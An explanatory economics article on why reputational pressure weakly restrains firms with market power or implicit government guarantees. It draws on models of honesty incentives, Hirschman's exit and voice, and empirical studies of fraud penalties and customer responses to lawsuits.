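# Weak reputational discipline of dominant and too-big-to-fail firms

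## How does reputation keep a firm honest, and what does it need to work?

Reputational discipline is the pressure on a firm to behave well because others are free to stop dealing with it. A diner who gets a bad meal eats elsewhere the next week. A bank that finds false figures in a borrower's accounts charges more for the next loan or refuses it. Customers, lenders, suppliers and employees are all counterparties of a firm, meaning that they deal with it by choice or contract, and they can make misconduct expensive without going to court. A firm's reputational penalty is the value it loses because counterparties now deal with it on worse terms, beyond any fines and damages.

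The idea that reputation keeps firms honest is old. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewelers earned more than workmen of equal or greater skill because customers had to trust them with precious metal. But reputational pressure depends on people being able to take their business elsewhere, and with some firms they cannot. A firm with market power can raise its prices or lower its quality without losing most of its customers. A firm is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that people expect a government to prevent it. How far reputation restrains either kind of firm depends on what the firm would lose by behaving badly.

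### Why a firm would pass up an easy profit

The standard account comes from Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They imagined a market in which no court enforces promises, managers care only about wealth, and buyers cannot judge a product until they have paid for it. A firm in that market can make a one-time gain by selling shoddy goods at the price of good ones. If every buyer then hears of it and leaves, the firm loses the profit it would have made from them in all later periods, so it stays honest as long as that future profit is worth more than the one-time gain. Under textbook competition, though, the price falls to the cost of production, so an honest firm has no extra profit to lose, even if every buyer hears about cheating. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler likened to "protection money".

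Such a premium ought to attract new firms until it disappears. Klein and Leffler answered that firms compete by spending it on things with little or no resale value, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one particular store. A firm loses that money if its customers leave, so the spending works like collateral. They also noticed that this works only if the firm's future is open-ended. If everyone knows when a firm will close, the firm will cheat in its last period. Buyers will therefore pay no premium in that period, which gives the firm a reason to cheat in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so buyers will never pay the premium.

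### The condition for honesty

The argument fits into one inequality. Let g be what a firm gains by cheating once and π the profit it makes in each period while it is honest. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm puts on profit one period ahead: if δ is 0.9, a hundred dollars next year count as ninety today. All later profits together are then worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). Real firms sometimes escape detection and seldom lose every customer, so two more terms belong in the sum. One is p, the chance that the misconduct comes to light, and the other is λ, the share of profit the firm loses for good once it does. Cheating does not pay as long as

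g ≤ p × λ × δπ/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the deterrent. With π = 100 and δ = 0.9, later profits are worth 900. If the chance of detection is p = 0.5, the firm expects to lose at most 450, and the exact amount depends on λ.

| Profit per period (π) | Share lost for good if caught (λ) | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 9 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 27 |

A firm whose customers mostly stay will cheat for any gain above 9, while an otherwise identical firm with mobile customers will cheat only for a gain above 180. Tripling the first firm's profit raises its threshold only to 27. A firm earning 300 would have to permanently lose about 13 percent of its profit to be deterred as much as a firm that earns 100 and loses 40 percent.

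It also matters where a profit of 300 comes from. A firm that cheats all its customers gains in proportion to their number, so g grows with size just as π does. Size therefore cancels out, leaving the margin on each sale. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) derives the smallest margin that keeps a firm honest when every customer learns of cheating and leaves. If the firm's market share is steady, the margin must be at least (1 − δ)/δ times what the firm saves by cutting quality. With δ = 0.9, a firm that could save $9 a unit by cutting quality needs a margin of only $1. Adding p = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 raises the required margin to $5. With λ = 0.02 it rises to $100, and few buyers would pay that much to stop a firm from saving $9 by cheating them.

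### Whether rivals help

Market power therefore increases what a firm has at stake but reduces the share of it at risk. It is unclear from theory alone which effect is larger, since the first is larger in some economic models and the second in others.

In Kranton's model, competition undermines firms' incentive to maintain quality. A firm saves the same amount by cutting quality whatever price it charges today, so its honesty depends only on the profits it expects later. It can therefore cut its price for one period, still credibly promise good quality, and win customers from its rivals. The price cut is profitable if those customers stay. But every firm has the same reason to cut its price, so the price premium that kept them all honest cannot last. Kranton suggested that guilds and professional associations may have protected quality by limiting competition.

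In *Imperfect competition and commitment*, Bar-Isaac (2004) argued that a firm has an incentive to behave well only if the cost of doing so is no more than the value of a good reputation minus the value of a bad one. A monopolist with a bad reputation still has customers, so a bad reputation may be worth nearly as much to it as a good one. Some competition can strengthen the incentive, because a firm with a bad reputation then loses market share as well as having to lower its price. With too many rivals, though, even a good reputation is worth almost nothing, and the incentive disappears. Bar-Isaac pointed out that Kranton's model rules out the helpful effect of competition by assumption, since a firm that cheats in that model can earn nothing afterward, however many rivals it has.

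In two further models, competition helps keep firms honest. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, showed that rivals give disappointed customers an alternative, and that the threat of losing those customers induces good firms to exert high effort. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, studied markets with fixed prices, such as much of healthcare and procurement, where buyers get only an imprecise impression of quality. The more sellers there are, the less likely a shoddy product is to make the best impression, so each seller gains less by skimping and buyers can be less suspicious. Wolitzky's sellers act only once and have no reputation to lose. In terms of the inequality, competition in his model reduces g without changing λ.

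Kranton worries that margins may be too thin to be worth protecting. This is seldom a dominant firm's problem. Such a firm usually has plenty of profit to lose but may not lose it, so λ is the term to examine.

### What makes the loss small

The most obvious cause of a small λ is a lack of rivals. An angry customer of the only electricity company in town can complain but has no other supplier to switch to.

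Customers can also be stuck with a firm that has rivals. A switching cost is the money, time, data or skill that a customer loses by changing supplier. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, so someone who leaves a messaging service alone can no longer use it to reach their friends. Customers are locked in when these costs and ties outweigh what they would gain by leaving. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how switching costs and network effects bind buyers to sellers when products are incompatible, and give the sellers lucrative power over them afterward. Firms compete for that power in advance with introductory offers and low opening prices. These may give customers something in return for being locked in later, but do not protect them against misconduct they did not foresee when they signed up.

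Reputational penalties tend to be small when a firm harms third parties, meaning people who have no dealings with it. A family living downwind of a smelter, for example, can't take its business elsewhere because it never bought from the smelter, and the smelter's customers may not care about the harm.

The last cause is the state. An implicit guarantee is a widely held expectation, written in no law, that a government will rescue a firm. Lenders who expect the government to repay them have little reason to charge a disgraced bank more, so the guarantee lowers λ. A government may also absorb part of the loss itself, through a bailout or a rise in regulated prices. If s is the share it absorbs, the condition becomes

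g ≤ (1 − s) × p × λ × δπ/(1 − δ)

With s = 0.75, the deterrent falls from 180 to 45. (λ already includes the effect of the lenders' calm, so s should cover only what the government pays on top of that.) On the other hand, Klein and Leffler argue that a long future favors honesty, and a firm that everyone expects to survive has a long future to protect. But this does little to keep the firm honest if its future profits are safe whatever it does.

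### Measuring a reputational penalty

Nobody can observe λ directly, so researchers look at share prices instead, assuming that these reflect what investors expect a firm to earn. When news of misconduct breaks, they measure the fall in the firm's value, subtract the fines and damages that investors could expect, and treat the rest as lost reputation. For accounting fraud, they must also subtract any part of the fall that only corrects a price inflated by false accounts.

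The best-known application is *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), in which Karpoff, Lee and Martin collected all 585 actions for financial misrepresentation that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Department of Justice began from 1978 through 2002. For each day with news of a case, from the first hint of trouble to the final settlement, they subtracted the market's return from the return on the firm's shares. On the day of the first bad news, the average firm's shares lost 25 percent relative to the market. The full calculation was possible for 384 firms, which lost an average of 38 percent over all the news days and $152.5 billion in total.

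Karpoff and colleagues estimated how far false accounts had inflated a firm's value by multiplying its largest yearly write-off during the affair by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. Suppose a firm overstates assets of $100 by $10, and investors in that industry pay $1.50 for each dollar of assets. The overstatement adds $15 to the firm's market value, which it loses when the truth comes out. For the 384 firms, this correction came to $37.4 billion, about a quarter of the loss. Fines and class-action settlements came to $13.6 billion, about 9 percent. They attributed the remaining $101.5 billion, two-thirds of the total, to lost reputation. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

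Multiplying the average fall by the reputational share gives a loss of roughly a quarter of a firm's value, which is a crude real-world counterpart to λ. A similarly crude counterpart to p is the ratio of enforcement actions to firms that restated their accounts, which was 40 percent, or 80 percent if half the restatements were innocent and are excluded. Both figures omit undiscovered frauds, so the true chance of getting caught is lower by an unknown amount.

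The weakness of the method is that it counts as lost reputation whatever part of the fall in a firm's value is left after the other losses are subtracted. Karpoff and colleagues deliberately included the time managers spend on investigations and the cost of new financial controls, neither of which a customer or lender imposes. The leftover also includes legal defense costs that firms did not report and anything investors learned about the business beyond the false figures, for instance that its growth had never been real. Karpoff and colleagues tested how much this could matter. When they raised the ratio of market to book value by half, the reputation loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. If defense costs had equaled all the fines and settlements, the reputation loss would still have been more than half of the total fall. The estimate is therefore probably right about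 the rough size of the penalty for the group as a whole. It is much noisier for single firms, since the leftover was zero or negative in 78 of the 384 cases.

Such calculations cannot separate the reactions of customers and lenders, because a fall in the share price looks the same whether buyers have left or banks have raised their rates. That distinction matters for a firm whose customers are captive but whose lenders are not. Karpoff and colleagues found that reputation accounted for a larger part of the loss at firms that did research and at firms with heavy debts, which hints that both customers and lenders reacted. They found no reliable link between a firm's size and the reputational part of its loss, though size is a poor stand-in for market power.

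Accounting fraud is also close to the best case for reputational discipline, because the people deceived are investors, who can sell within minutes. Karpoff and colleagues judged the losses unusually large compared with those for other kinds of misconduct.

### Survival, owners and managers

The inequality treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but in practice the organization, its owners and its managers can fare quite differently after a scandal. The organization may fail, its owners may lose money, or its managers may lose their jobs, and any of these can happen without the others.

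In the accounting cases, firms, shareholders and managers all tended to suffer. Of the 384 firms, 190 failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, and shareholders took the losses described above. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed all 2,206 people whom the authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions through September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 percent had lost their jobs, and most of those were explicitly fired. The 93 percent figure leaves out managers who took part but whom the authorities never named.

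A dominant or protected firm can survive even when its shareholders or managers are punished. A government can rescue a bank, wipe out its shareholders and dismiss its board, and the bank keeps operating. A company with captive customers can replace its chief executive and lose hardly any business. The managers' fate may matter most for deterrence, since they decide whether to commit misconduct, and each weighs a personal bonus against a personal risk. The threat of dismissal could in principle restrain them even where customers cannot leave. But someone has to want to dismiss them, and Karpoff and colleagues found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs the more their misconduct had cost shareholders.

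## What can customers do when they cannot leave?

A customer who cannot leave a firm can still complain to it, sue it or ask a politician to step in. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how firms, organizations and states respond to decline, the economist Albert Hirschman called such responses "voice", meaning any attempt to change an organization from within or through politics. He called leaving the organization "exit". Economists at the time wrote mostly about exit, and political scientists mostly about voice. Hirschman examined how each affects the other and argued that the chance to leave can make an organization worse.

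### How managers find out

Hirschman assumed that every organization lets its standards slip from time to time, and that its managers can usually repair the damage if they notice soon enough and have a reason to act. When customers leave, which he called exit, the fall in sales gives managers both the warning and the reason. Exit works best when alert customers leave quickly and less alert ones keep paying, which gives the firm time to recover. If everyone left at once, the firm would fail before it could fix anything.

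However, managers cannot tell from falling sales what is wrong. Hirschman (1980), in a follow-up article to the book, contrasted the detail in a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". If several firms are equally bad, unhappy customers may keep switching among them, so that each firm gains customers as fast as it loses them and managers see no drop in sales.

Customers can use voice to tell managers exactly what has gone wrong. They can also pressure managers by taking up their time, embarrassing them or bringing in someone with authority over them. But complaining takes effort, and any improvement benefits customers who kept quiet as much as those who spoke, so each customer has a reason to wait for someone else to complain.

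Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that keeps people with an organization after a better alternative has appeared. He valued it because it delays exit. Loyal customers who care about quality stay for a while and try to improve it, and managers may take notice when people who would clearly rather stay threaten to leave. If those customers would never leave, managers can ignore the threat.

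### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman's argument began with a puzzle from Nigeria, where he studied development projects in the 1960s. Peanuts grown in the north travelled some 800 miles to port. Railways can normally carry heavy freight over such distances more cheaply than trucks, yet they were losing the business to trucks. Competition should have forced the railways to improve, but they did not fix even their most obvious failings.

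In Hirschman's explanation, the shippers who most needed reliable transport moved to trucks when the rail service got worse. The railways lost revenue, but their managers had little reason to worry because they could count on the national treasury to cover the losses. The shippers who left were also the people most likely to have made trouble, and they no longer had much reason to complain about the trains. The government therefore came under little pressure to attempt a politically difficult reform, and the service stayed bad. Hirschman thought that without the trucks, the same shippers would have raised an outcry that was harder to ignore than a loss of revenue.

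In the previous section's condition for honesty, the railways had a large λ, since customers did leave. But s, the share of the loss that the state absorbs, was close to 1, so losing customers did not discipline the railways. The case illustrates Hirschman's theory but does not test it, because he could not observe a Nigeria without trucks, where the shippers might have protested to no effect.

### Why the most demanding customers go first

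An invented example shows how the railways could lose their critics before their other customers. Suppose a railway charges $20 to carry a load and trucks charge $30. Trucks score 9 out of 10 for quality and the railway scores 8. Three shippers send one load each, and they value a point of quality at $8, $4 and $2. A shipper switches to trucks once the extra quality is worth more to it than the extra $10.

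| Shipper | Worth of trucks' extra quality, railway at 8 | Railway at 7 | Railway at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ($8 a point) | $8 | $16 | $24 |
| B ($4 a point) | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| C ($2 a point) | $2 | $4 | $6 |

Nobody switches while the railway's quality score is 8. A leaves when it falls to 7, and B leaves when it falls to 6. C, who cares least about quality, still uses the railway.

When A leaves, the railway loses a third of its revenue, but its customers' combined stake in better service falls by more than half. Each lost point of quality cost the three customers $14 in total, but it costs the remaining two only $6. If the state then replaces the missing $20, the railway's revenue is unchanged and its managers no longer face their keenest critic.

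The order in which customers leave depends on the alternative. Demanding customers leave first when the alternative is better and more expensive, as a private school often is compared with a public one. Suppose instead that the shippers' only other choice is a barge that costs $15 and scores 5. When the railway's score falls to 7, its two-point advantage is still worth $16 to A and $8 to B, but only $4 to C. C therefore leaves to save $5, while A stays and complains.

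### The lazy monopoly

Hirschman described a "lazy monopoly", whose managers would rather have a quiet life than squeeze customers for as much profit as possible, which is economists' usual worry about monopolies. These managers may welcome a little competition because it draws away their most troublesome customers. One of his examples was an electricity company in a poor country whose most demanding customers get tired of power cuts and buy their own generators. He saw the same motive in Latin American rulers who encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

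Not everyone can escape a bad public service this way. In *Neighbourhood effects and household responses to water supply problems in Nigerian cities*, Acey found preliminary signs that neighborhoods in Lagos and Benin City with more migrants and renters tended to respond to failing water supplies with exit rather than voice. This fits the idea that people with weaker ties to a place are less inclined to fight for its services, but it doesn't establish that the services got worse because they left.

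Hirschman concluded that a complete monopoly can be better than one that some customers can leave. This holds if alert customers are leaving without their exit disciplining the organization, and if those customers could use their voice effectively once they had to stay.

The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose the railway is at 7 and a ban on trucks forces A to come back. A loses $6, because the trucks' extra quality was worth $16 to A and cost $10. If A's complaints then restore the lost point, A ends up $2 better off than with trucks, B gains $4 and C gains $2. Together the three shippers gain $8 if the complaints succeed and lose $6 if they fail, so the ban helps them on average only if the chance of success is above 43 percent. If managers can safely ignore A, the ban leaves A worse off without helping B or C.

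### Complaints, lawsuits and politics

Whether voice succeeds depends a great deal on whom the customer addresses. In *Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty*, Dowding and John (2008) split voice into several kinds to study local public services, because complaining about one's own treatment differs from voting or organizing with others. For a firm's customers, the useful division is among complaints to the firm, lawsuits, and politics or regulation.

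Customers can easily complain to the firm, but the firm decides what to do about it. When customers cannot leave, the firm doesn't risk losing their business by ignoring them, so managers need another reason to respond, such as pride in their work or fear of bad publicity.

Customers who cannot leave a firm can still sue it, and a court can make the firm pay. They need to show that the firm broke a law, and the evidence may be in the firm's own files. There must also be enough money at stake to justify a lawsuit. A firm that overcharges a million customers by $30 each gains $30 million, but hardly any of them would hire a lawyer to recover $30. Where the law allows it, a class action can solve this problem by combining their claims.

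Politicians and regulators can change how a firm operates as well as punish it. A regulator acting for captive customers may be able to inspect the firm, set its prices or fine it. But customers have to organize well enough to hold the attention of officials whom the firm lobbies all year. People who never bought anything from the firm can also appeal to politicians and regulators, and sometimes they can sue.

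In the follow-up article, Hirschman suggested that customers will leave over a decline in the taste of a food but speak up over a health hazard. When the public interest is at stake, some people find campaigning rewarding in itself, so the effort no longer deters them. He pointed to American universities that, around 1970, began pressing companies in which they held shares about pollution and racial discrimination, whereas investors had traditionally just sold their shares. Customers who cannot leave a firm are therefore likely to protest more loudly about a danger than about a slow decline in service, even if the decline harms them more in total.

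### Do captive customers complain more?

Hirschman saw two opposing effects. Customers who cannot leave have more reason to complain, but the firm has less reason to listen, and those who expect to be ignored may not bother. It isn't clear from the theory alone which effect is larger.

Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, examined complaints about local telephone service that customers in the United States sent to the Federal Communications Commission, the national regulator. Customers sent fewer complaints where competition was greater, even when the study controlled for how good they thought the service was. Without that control, the difference may simply reflect worse service from dominant firms rather than a greater readiness to complain among their customers.

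To study complaints made directly to firms, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, collected every tweet that mentioned one of seven major US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. They matched many of the tweets to the writer's home city and compared the number each airline received on a given day with its delays and cancellations there. They used daily changes within each city to separate customers' readiness to complain from an airline's usual quality. The same decline in punctuality produced about 85 percent more tweets where an airline ran 30 to 50 percent of the city's flights than where it ran less than 15 percent, and more than twice as many where it ran over half.

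Gans and colleagues explained this with a model of an unwritten bargain. A customer who suffers bad service can complain, and the firm can then offer a concession. If it offers none, the customer leaves. The firm will concede at most what it expects to earn from that customer in future. This amount is higher where competition is weak and margins are high. Suppose complaining costs a customer $20 in time and trouble. A firm that expects to earn $90 from keeping that customer can credibly offer enough to make a complaint worthwhile, but a firm that expects to earn only $9 cannot, so the customer has no reason to complain. The airlines' behavior fitted this model. They replied publicly to 21.4 percent of tweets, and were more likely to reply to people from cities where they ran over 30 percent of flights and to people who mentioned a frequent-flier program.

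But the bargain depends on the customer's threat to leave. The model has at least two firms, and even an airline with over half of a city's flights usually has some rivals there. The results therefore suggest that dominant firms listen to profitable customers they could still lose, but reveal little about customers who have nowhere to go. The concession in the model also goes only to the person who complains, so a firm could buy off its critics one by one and keep giving everyone else bad service. An airline could also reply to complaints on Twitter without becoming more punctual. Miller (2016), in discussion slides that the US Federal Trade Commission published, asked whether voice helps discipline firms at all, since the study measured what causes complaints but not their effects.

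In *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, James and John (2021) report an experiment that did include a group with no alternative provider. They asked 1,528 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that their doctors' practice had declined sharply from an outstanding standard, and randomly told them that there were no, one or four other practices within five miles. The number of alternatives had no detectable effect on whether people said they would complain, alone or with other patients, or on how effective they thought complaining would be. The question was hypothetical and concerned a trusted public service, so the result is weak evidence about real disputes with companies.

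In the same experiment, participants who read that the practice had admitted the decline and claimed to be working on it were 3.3 points more satisfied, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who read that it had not responded. Among people with an alternative, the intention to leave was 1.13 points lower. Firms might find this result more useful, since an acknowledgment and a promise calmed people before they had seen any improvement.

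### Can voice work without exit?

Critics have long complained that Hirschman's framework is too loose to test. The political theorist Brian Barry, reviewing the book in 1974, called loyalty an ad hoc "equation filler" that could account for almost any outcome. He also objected that exit and voice are separate decisions. A customer can complain while leaving, or stay and say nothing. Captive customers who do not complain may be content, or they may have given up.

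Formal models in political science raise a more damaging objection. In a 2017 article, William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder argued that voice has power only when the speaker can leave. In their example, the Wallenberg family controlled 40 percent of the Swedish stock market and could move its money abroad. Swedish governments, even under the Social Democrats, therefore kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to say anything. Workers could not move so easily, so they had no such influence over the government. On this view, preventing the alert customers of a lazy monopoly from leaving would only make them as powerless as its other customers.

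*Taking Voice Seriously* argues that such models assume people have already organized, and so overlook how being trapped can itself bring them together. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, nobody can stop buying it, and people who would never have protested alone may join in once they see others in the same position. Voice can therefore be strong both when exit is easy and when it is impossible. It is weakest in between, when enough people can leave to break up a protest but too few leave to do any damage.

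This makes Hirschman's preference for a complete monopoly more plausible, but only where protesters have some power over their targets. A government can lose an election or face an uprising. The managers of a private firm answer to its shareholders, who lose nothing when angry customers keep paying. Those customers need a court, regulator or legislature that can penalize the firm.

In this framework, only voice backed by law can discipline a firm that nobody can leave. If lenders, suppliers and staff are as captive as the customers, λ is zero and the reputational deterrent disappears. If a court or regulator would take an amount F from the firm with probability q, the firm will behave only if g ≤ q × F. A firm that could gain $50 million by cheating and would face a $100 million fine will therefore behave only if it believes the chance of being fined is at least one in two. A bad reputation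 can still hurt such a firm by raising q, since prosecutors and legislators are more likely to pursue a company that the public already distrusts.

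## Do customers punish misconduct less when a firm has few rivals?

Most dominant firms have some rivals that customers can switch to. How secure these firms are depends on how fast λ, the share of profit a firm loses once misconduct comes to light, shrinks as rivals become scarcer. The most direct evidence comes from *Competition and the Reputational Costs of Litigation* (von Meyerinck, Pursiainen and Schmid, 2025), which used mobile phone location data to count visits to shops and restaurants before and after shareholders sued the companies behind them.

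### Following customers by phone

The lawsuits were securities class actions, in which shareholders jointly accuse a company of misleading them. Von Meyerinck and colleagues studied 29 suits from March 2018 through February 2020. The sued companies, which included CVS, Costco, Sprint and Papa John's, had 25,155 outlets in total. The researchers compared these with 123,129 outlets of other firms in the same ZIP codes and narrow industry categories. The data covered about a tenth of US mobile phones and ran from five months before each suit to five months after.

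Visits to the sued companies' outlets fell by about 4 percent relative to the comparison outlets in the month of the suit and the five months after it. The drop was larger when press coverage of the company turned more negative. The amount of coverage made no detectable difference.

Von Meyerinck and colleagues measured competition with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly has an HHI of 1, and a market with many small firms has an HHI close to 0. They calculated market share by counting outlets, so a firm with two of the ten pharmacies in a ZIP code has a share of 0.2. The table applies their estimates to three imaginary ZIP codes with ten outlets each.

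| Who owns the ten outlets | Calculation | HHI | Expected change in visits after a suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms, one each | 10 × 0.1² | 0.10 | −7% |
| Five firms, two each | 5 × 0.2² | 0.20 | −5% |
| One firm with six, four firms with one each | 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² | 0.40 | +1% |

The last figure comes from fitting a straight line to the data, and in practice it means no change in visits rather than a gain from being sued. An increase in competition of one standard deviation, or about 0.13 on the index, added roughly 4 percentage points to the fall in visits. A separate estimate for outlets with only one competing brand in their ZIP code showed no fall.

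The fall was larger when an outlet faced more competition within its narrow industry category, but competition across the whole sector had no additional effect. An angry pizza customer can switch to a burger restaurant but not to a hotel. Rivals in the same ZIP code also mattered more than rivals elsewhere in the state. Outlets with more competition were more likely to close after a suit.

### Pizza chains and pharmacies

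The outlets' rivals were not randomly assigned, so comparing competitive ZIP codes with concentrated ones partly means comparing fast food with pharmacies. Papa John's had about 18 comparison outlets for each of its own and the fast-food chain Sonic had about 13, while the pharmacy chains CVS and Walgreens had about one. Pharmacies keep their customers' prescriptions on file, so leaving one is more trouble than leaving a pizza chain, even if another pharmacy is across the road.

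The accusations differed too. The suit against Papa John's concerned alleged sexual harassment by its executives, which diners can resent without understanding securities law. The cleanest test would compare outlets of the same company after a single suit. Von Meyerinck and colleagues describe their result as this kind of comparison, but the regressions they report do not include a separate average effect for each suit, so differences between companies can also influence the estimate.

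It is also unclear how much of the fall in visits was punishment. Shareholders often sue after managers have hidden bad news about the business, and that news may be that customers were already leaving. Visits fell by nearly 10 percent when the researchers used a smaller sample and counted from the start of the alleged deception instead of from the lawsuit. They suggest that this date may better capture when customers reacted to the misconduct, but customers could hardly have reacted to a deception that nobody had yet exposed. A chain that was losing its appeal would also lose more customers where they had more alternatives, even if they were not punishing it.

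On the other hand, visits fell more in counties that were more religious, had stronger civic ties or were more Republican. Von Meyerinck and colleagues take this as a sign that customers were acting partly on moral grounds, since worries about quality should have been similar everywhere. It makes little difference to the firm whether customers leave out of moral disgust or because they doubt the quality of the food. Both are reputational losses, unlike a decline that began before anyone knew of the misconduct.

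One possible bias works against their finding. Visits to the comparison outlets rose slightly after the suits, presumably because some customers moved there, and this widens the measured gap between sued and comparison outlets. If 4 in every 100 customers leave a sued outlet for its only rival, which is the same size, the outlet loses 4 percent, the rival gains 4 percent, and the gap is 8 points. If those customers spread evenly across ten such rivals, each rival gains 0.4 percent and the gap is 4.4 points. The gap should therefore have looked largest where there was only one rival, but there was no gap in those cases.

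The method cannot cover true monopolies, because an outlet with no rivals in its ZIP code has no comparison outlets and drops out of the sample. The index also gives every outlet in a ZIP code the same score, whatever its firm's share of the market. In the third imaginary ZIP code, all ten outlets score 0.40, although a customer angry with one of the small firms has nine other outlets to choose from and a customer angry with the large firm has only four.

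### Share prices and revenue

Von Meyerinck and colleagues repeated the test on much larger samples that went back to 1996 and were not limited to retailers. In 3,074 suits, the sued company's shares fell by an average of nearly 10 percent, relative to what the market's movements would have predicted, from ten trading days before the suit to one day after it. The fall was about 1 percentage point larger when competition was one standard deviation higher. Companies with no competitor in their industry category lost only about 5 percent.

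However, competition was a minor influence, since the HHI by itself explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in these losses. The index covered only companies in a database of published accounts, so it missed privately owned rivals. Share prices also reflect expected settlements and bad business news as well as lost customers.

Revenue is a more direct measure of what customers do. In a sample of 3,438 lawsuits, the sued companies' revenue fell by 7 to 8 percent over the following year relative to other firms in the same industry. The drop was about 1.5 percentage points larger when competition was one standard deviation higher, and relative revenue again did not fall at companies with a single competitor.

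Visits to outlets returned to their earlier level after about six months, but revenue did not recover in the two years that the researchers tracked. How long the damage lasts makes a large difference to λ. If profit moves in line with visits, losing 4 percent of it for half a year costs a company 2 percent of one year's profit. With δ at 0.9, all later profits together are worth nine years' profit, so λ would be about 0.002. A permanent loss of 7 percent would make it 0.07, more than 30 times as large. The researchers suggest that companies may have cut prices to win customers back, which would restore visits without restoring revenue. But the visit and revenue samples consist largely of different companies, so the two results may not conflict.

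All of these samples leave out financial firms, so they offer no evidence about banks. For other companies, the direction of the effect is fairly well supported because all three tests agree on it, and the revenue result makes it less likely that the whole pattern comes from pizza and pharmacies. The size of the effect is not well supported. Von Meyerinck and colleagues suggest that courts may need to award higher punitive damages against firms with market power, to make up for weaker punishment by customers.

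### When the customer is another company

A large company that buys parts or services has more at stake than a diner and more staff to investigate its suppliers. Johnson, Xie and Yi (2014), summarized by the CFA Institute, examined how such customers respond when a supplier commits fraud. From 2,645 class actions filed between 1996 and 2009, they identified 168 accused firms that had a large corporate customer and matched each with a similar firm in the same industry. They checked whether the relationship ended, whether the customer accounted for a smaller share of the supplier's sales, and whether the customer spent a smaller share of its budget with the supplier.

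The accused firms' revenue fell and their selling costs rose. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the average firm lost $104 million in value from lower sales and $138 million from higher selling costs. The average firm paid $1.9 million in government fines and $11.7 million in class-action settlements. Most of the estimated loss lies in future years, so its size depends on how long the damage lasts, but the estimates would have to be more than ten times too high for the legal penalties to equal the loss.

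The large customers' share prices also fell on the days news of the fraud came out. Investors evidently expected the fraud to hurt the customers too, perhaps because a dependable supplier is hard to replace.

The supplier in this study is in nearly the opposite position to a dominant firm, because it relies on one big buyer that can hurt it badly by leaving. The results show how severe a reputational penalty can be when the customer has more bargaining power, and suggest that business customers act on news of fraud. The results don't show what the same buyers would do if only one company made the part they needed.

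### Why economic theory gives two answers

Hörner, who argued that rivals keep firms honest, started from a problem that the economist Bengt Holmström had identified, which is that a monopolist can slack off more safely as its reputation improves. Customers cannot see how hard a firm is trying, and even a careful firm sometimes turns out a bad product. Suppose that a good firm succeeds 90 percent of the time when it tries and a bad firm succeeds 50 percent of the time. After years of good service, customers are 99 percent sure that the local monopolist is a good firm. If it then lets them down once, they mostly blame bad luck and are still 95 percent sure. Their expected success rate falls from 89.6 to 88.1 percent. If the monopolist's price follows their expectations, the failure costs it less than 2 percent of its revenue.

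If a rival with an unblemished record offers the same terms, even a small loss of trust is enough to make customers switch, because they judge the firm against its rival rather than on its own. In the version of his model that Hörner studied most closely, customers leave after a single disappointment, which gives firms a strong reason to try but also drives out good firms that were unlucky. Hörner assumed that switching costs nothing. He also cautioned that competition is unlikely to help where customers know little and firms have only limited and costly control over quality.

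Kranton worried that price cuts would erode the margin that keeps firms honest. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a firm that could save $9 a unit by cutting quality needs a margin of $1, so if good quality costs $10 a unit, it charges $11. Suppose it has 100 customers, cuts its price to $10.50 for one period and attracts 50 more. If the newcomers stay, the firm gives up $25 of profit now and earns an extra $50 in every later period. Customers can still trust its promise of quality, because cheating all 150 of them would gain the firm $1,350 but lose it future profits worth just as much.

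The argument fails if the newcomers only want a bargain. The firm would still gain $1,350 by cheating 150 customers, but it would risk only $900 in future profits because 50 of them would leave anyway, so customers would be right to distrust the offer.

The two models differ in how customers interpret a low price. Hörner's customers take it as a sign that the firm is about to stop trying, so a price cut attracts nobody. As Bar-Isaac noted, this is why the premium in Hörner's model survives even perfect competition. Kranton's customers instead work out what the firm stands to lose, and accept the lower price if honesty would still be profitable. Both reactions are easy to imagine, since many people would be wary of discounted surgery but happy to buy discounted gasoline.

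Kranton supported her argument with some evidence that more profitable US airlines had better safety records, especially among small carriers, and that quality suffered when Britain introduced competitive bidding for some health services. The phone data cannot refute her argument because they measure how many customers leave after misconduct, not whether firms had enough profit at stake to behave well in the first place.

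If weaker discipline led to more misconduct, firms with few rivals might face more lawsuits. Von Meyerinck and colleagues found little relationship between competition and a firm's chance of being sued once they controlled for differences between states or between firms. But lawsuits are a poor measure of misconduct because shareholders tend to sue after a sharp fall in the share price. If investors expect customers to stay, the price may not fall far enough to prompt a suit.

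### Uber and Arthur Andersen

Large firms often have captive customers, so it is hard to tell whether their size or their customers' inability to leave protects them. Two very large companies whose customers could leave help to separate these effects.

In January 2017, a campaign called #DeleteUber urged people to drop the ride-hailing company Uber, which critics accused of trying to profit from a taxi strike at a New York airport. Uber was much bigger than its American rival Lyft, but a rider could install Lyft's app in about a minute. Uber later told investors that hundreds of thousands of customers had stopped using its service within days. They were a small fraction of its tens of millions of riders, and its worldwide business kept growing that year.

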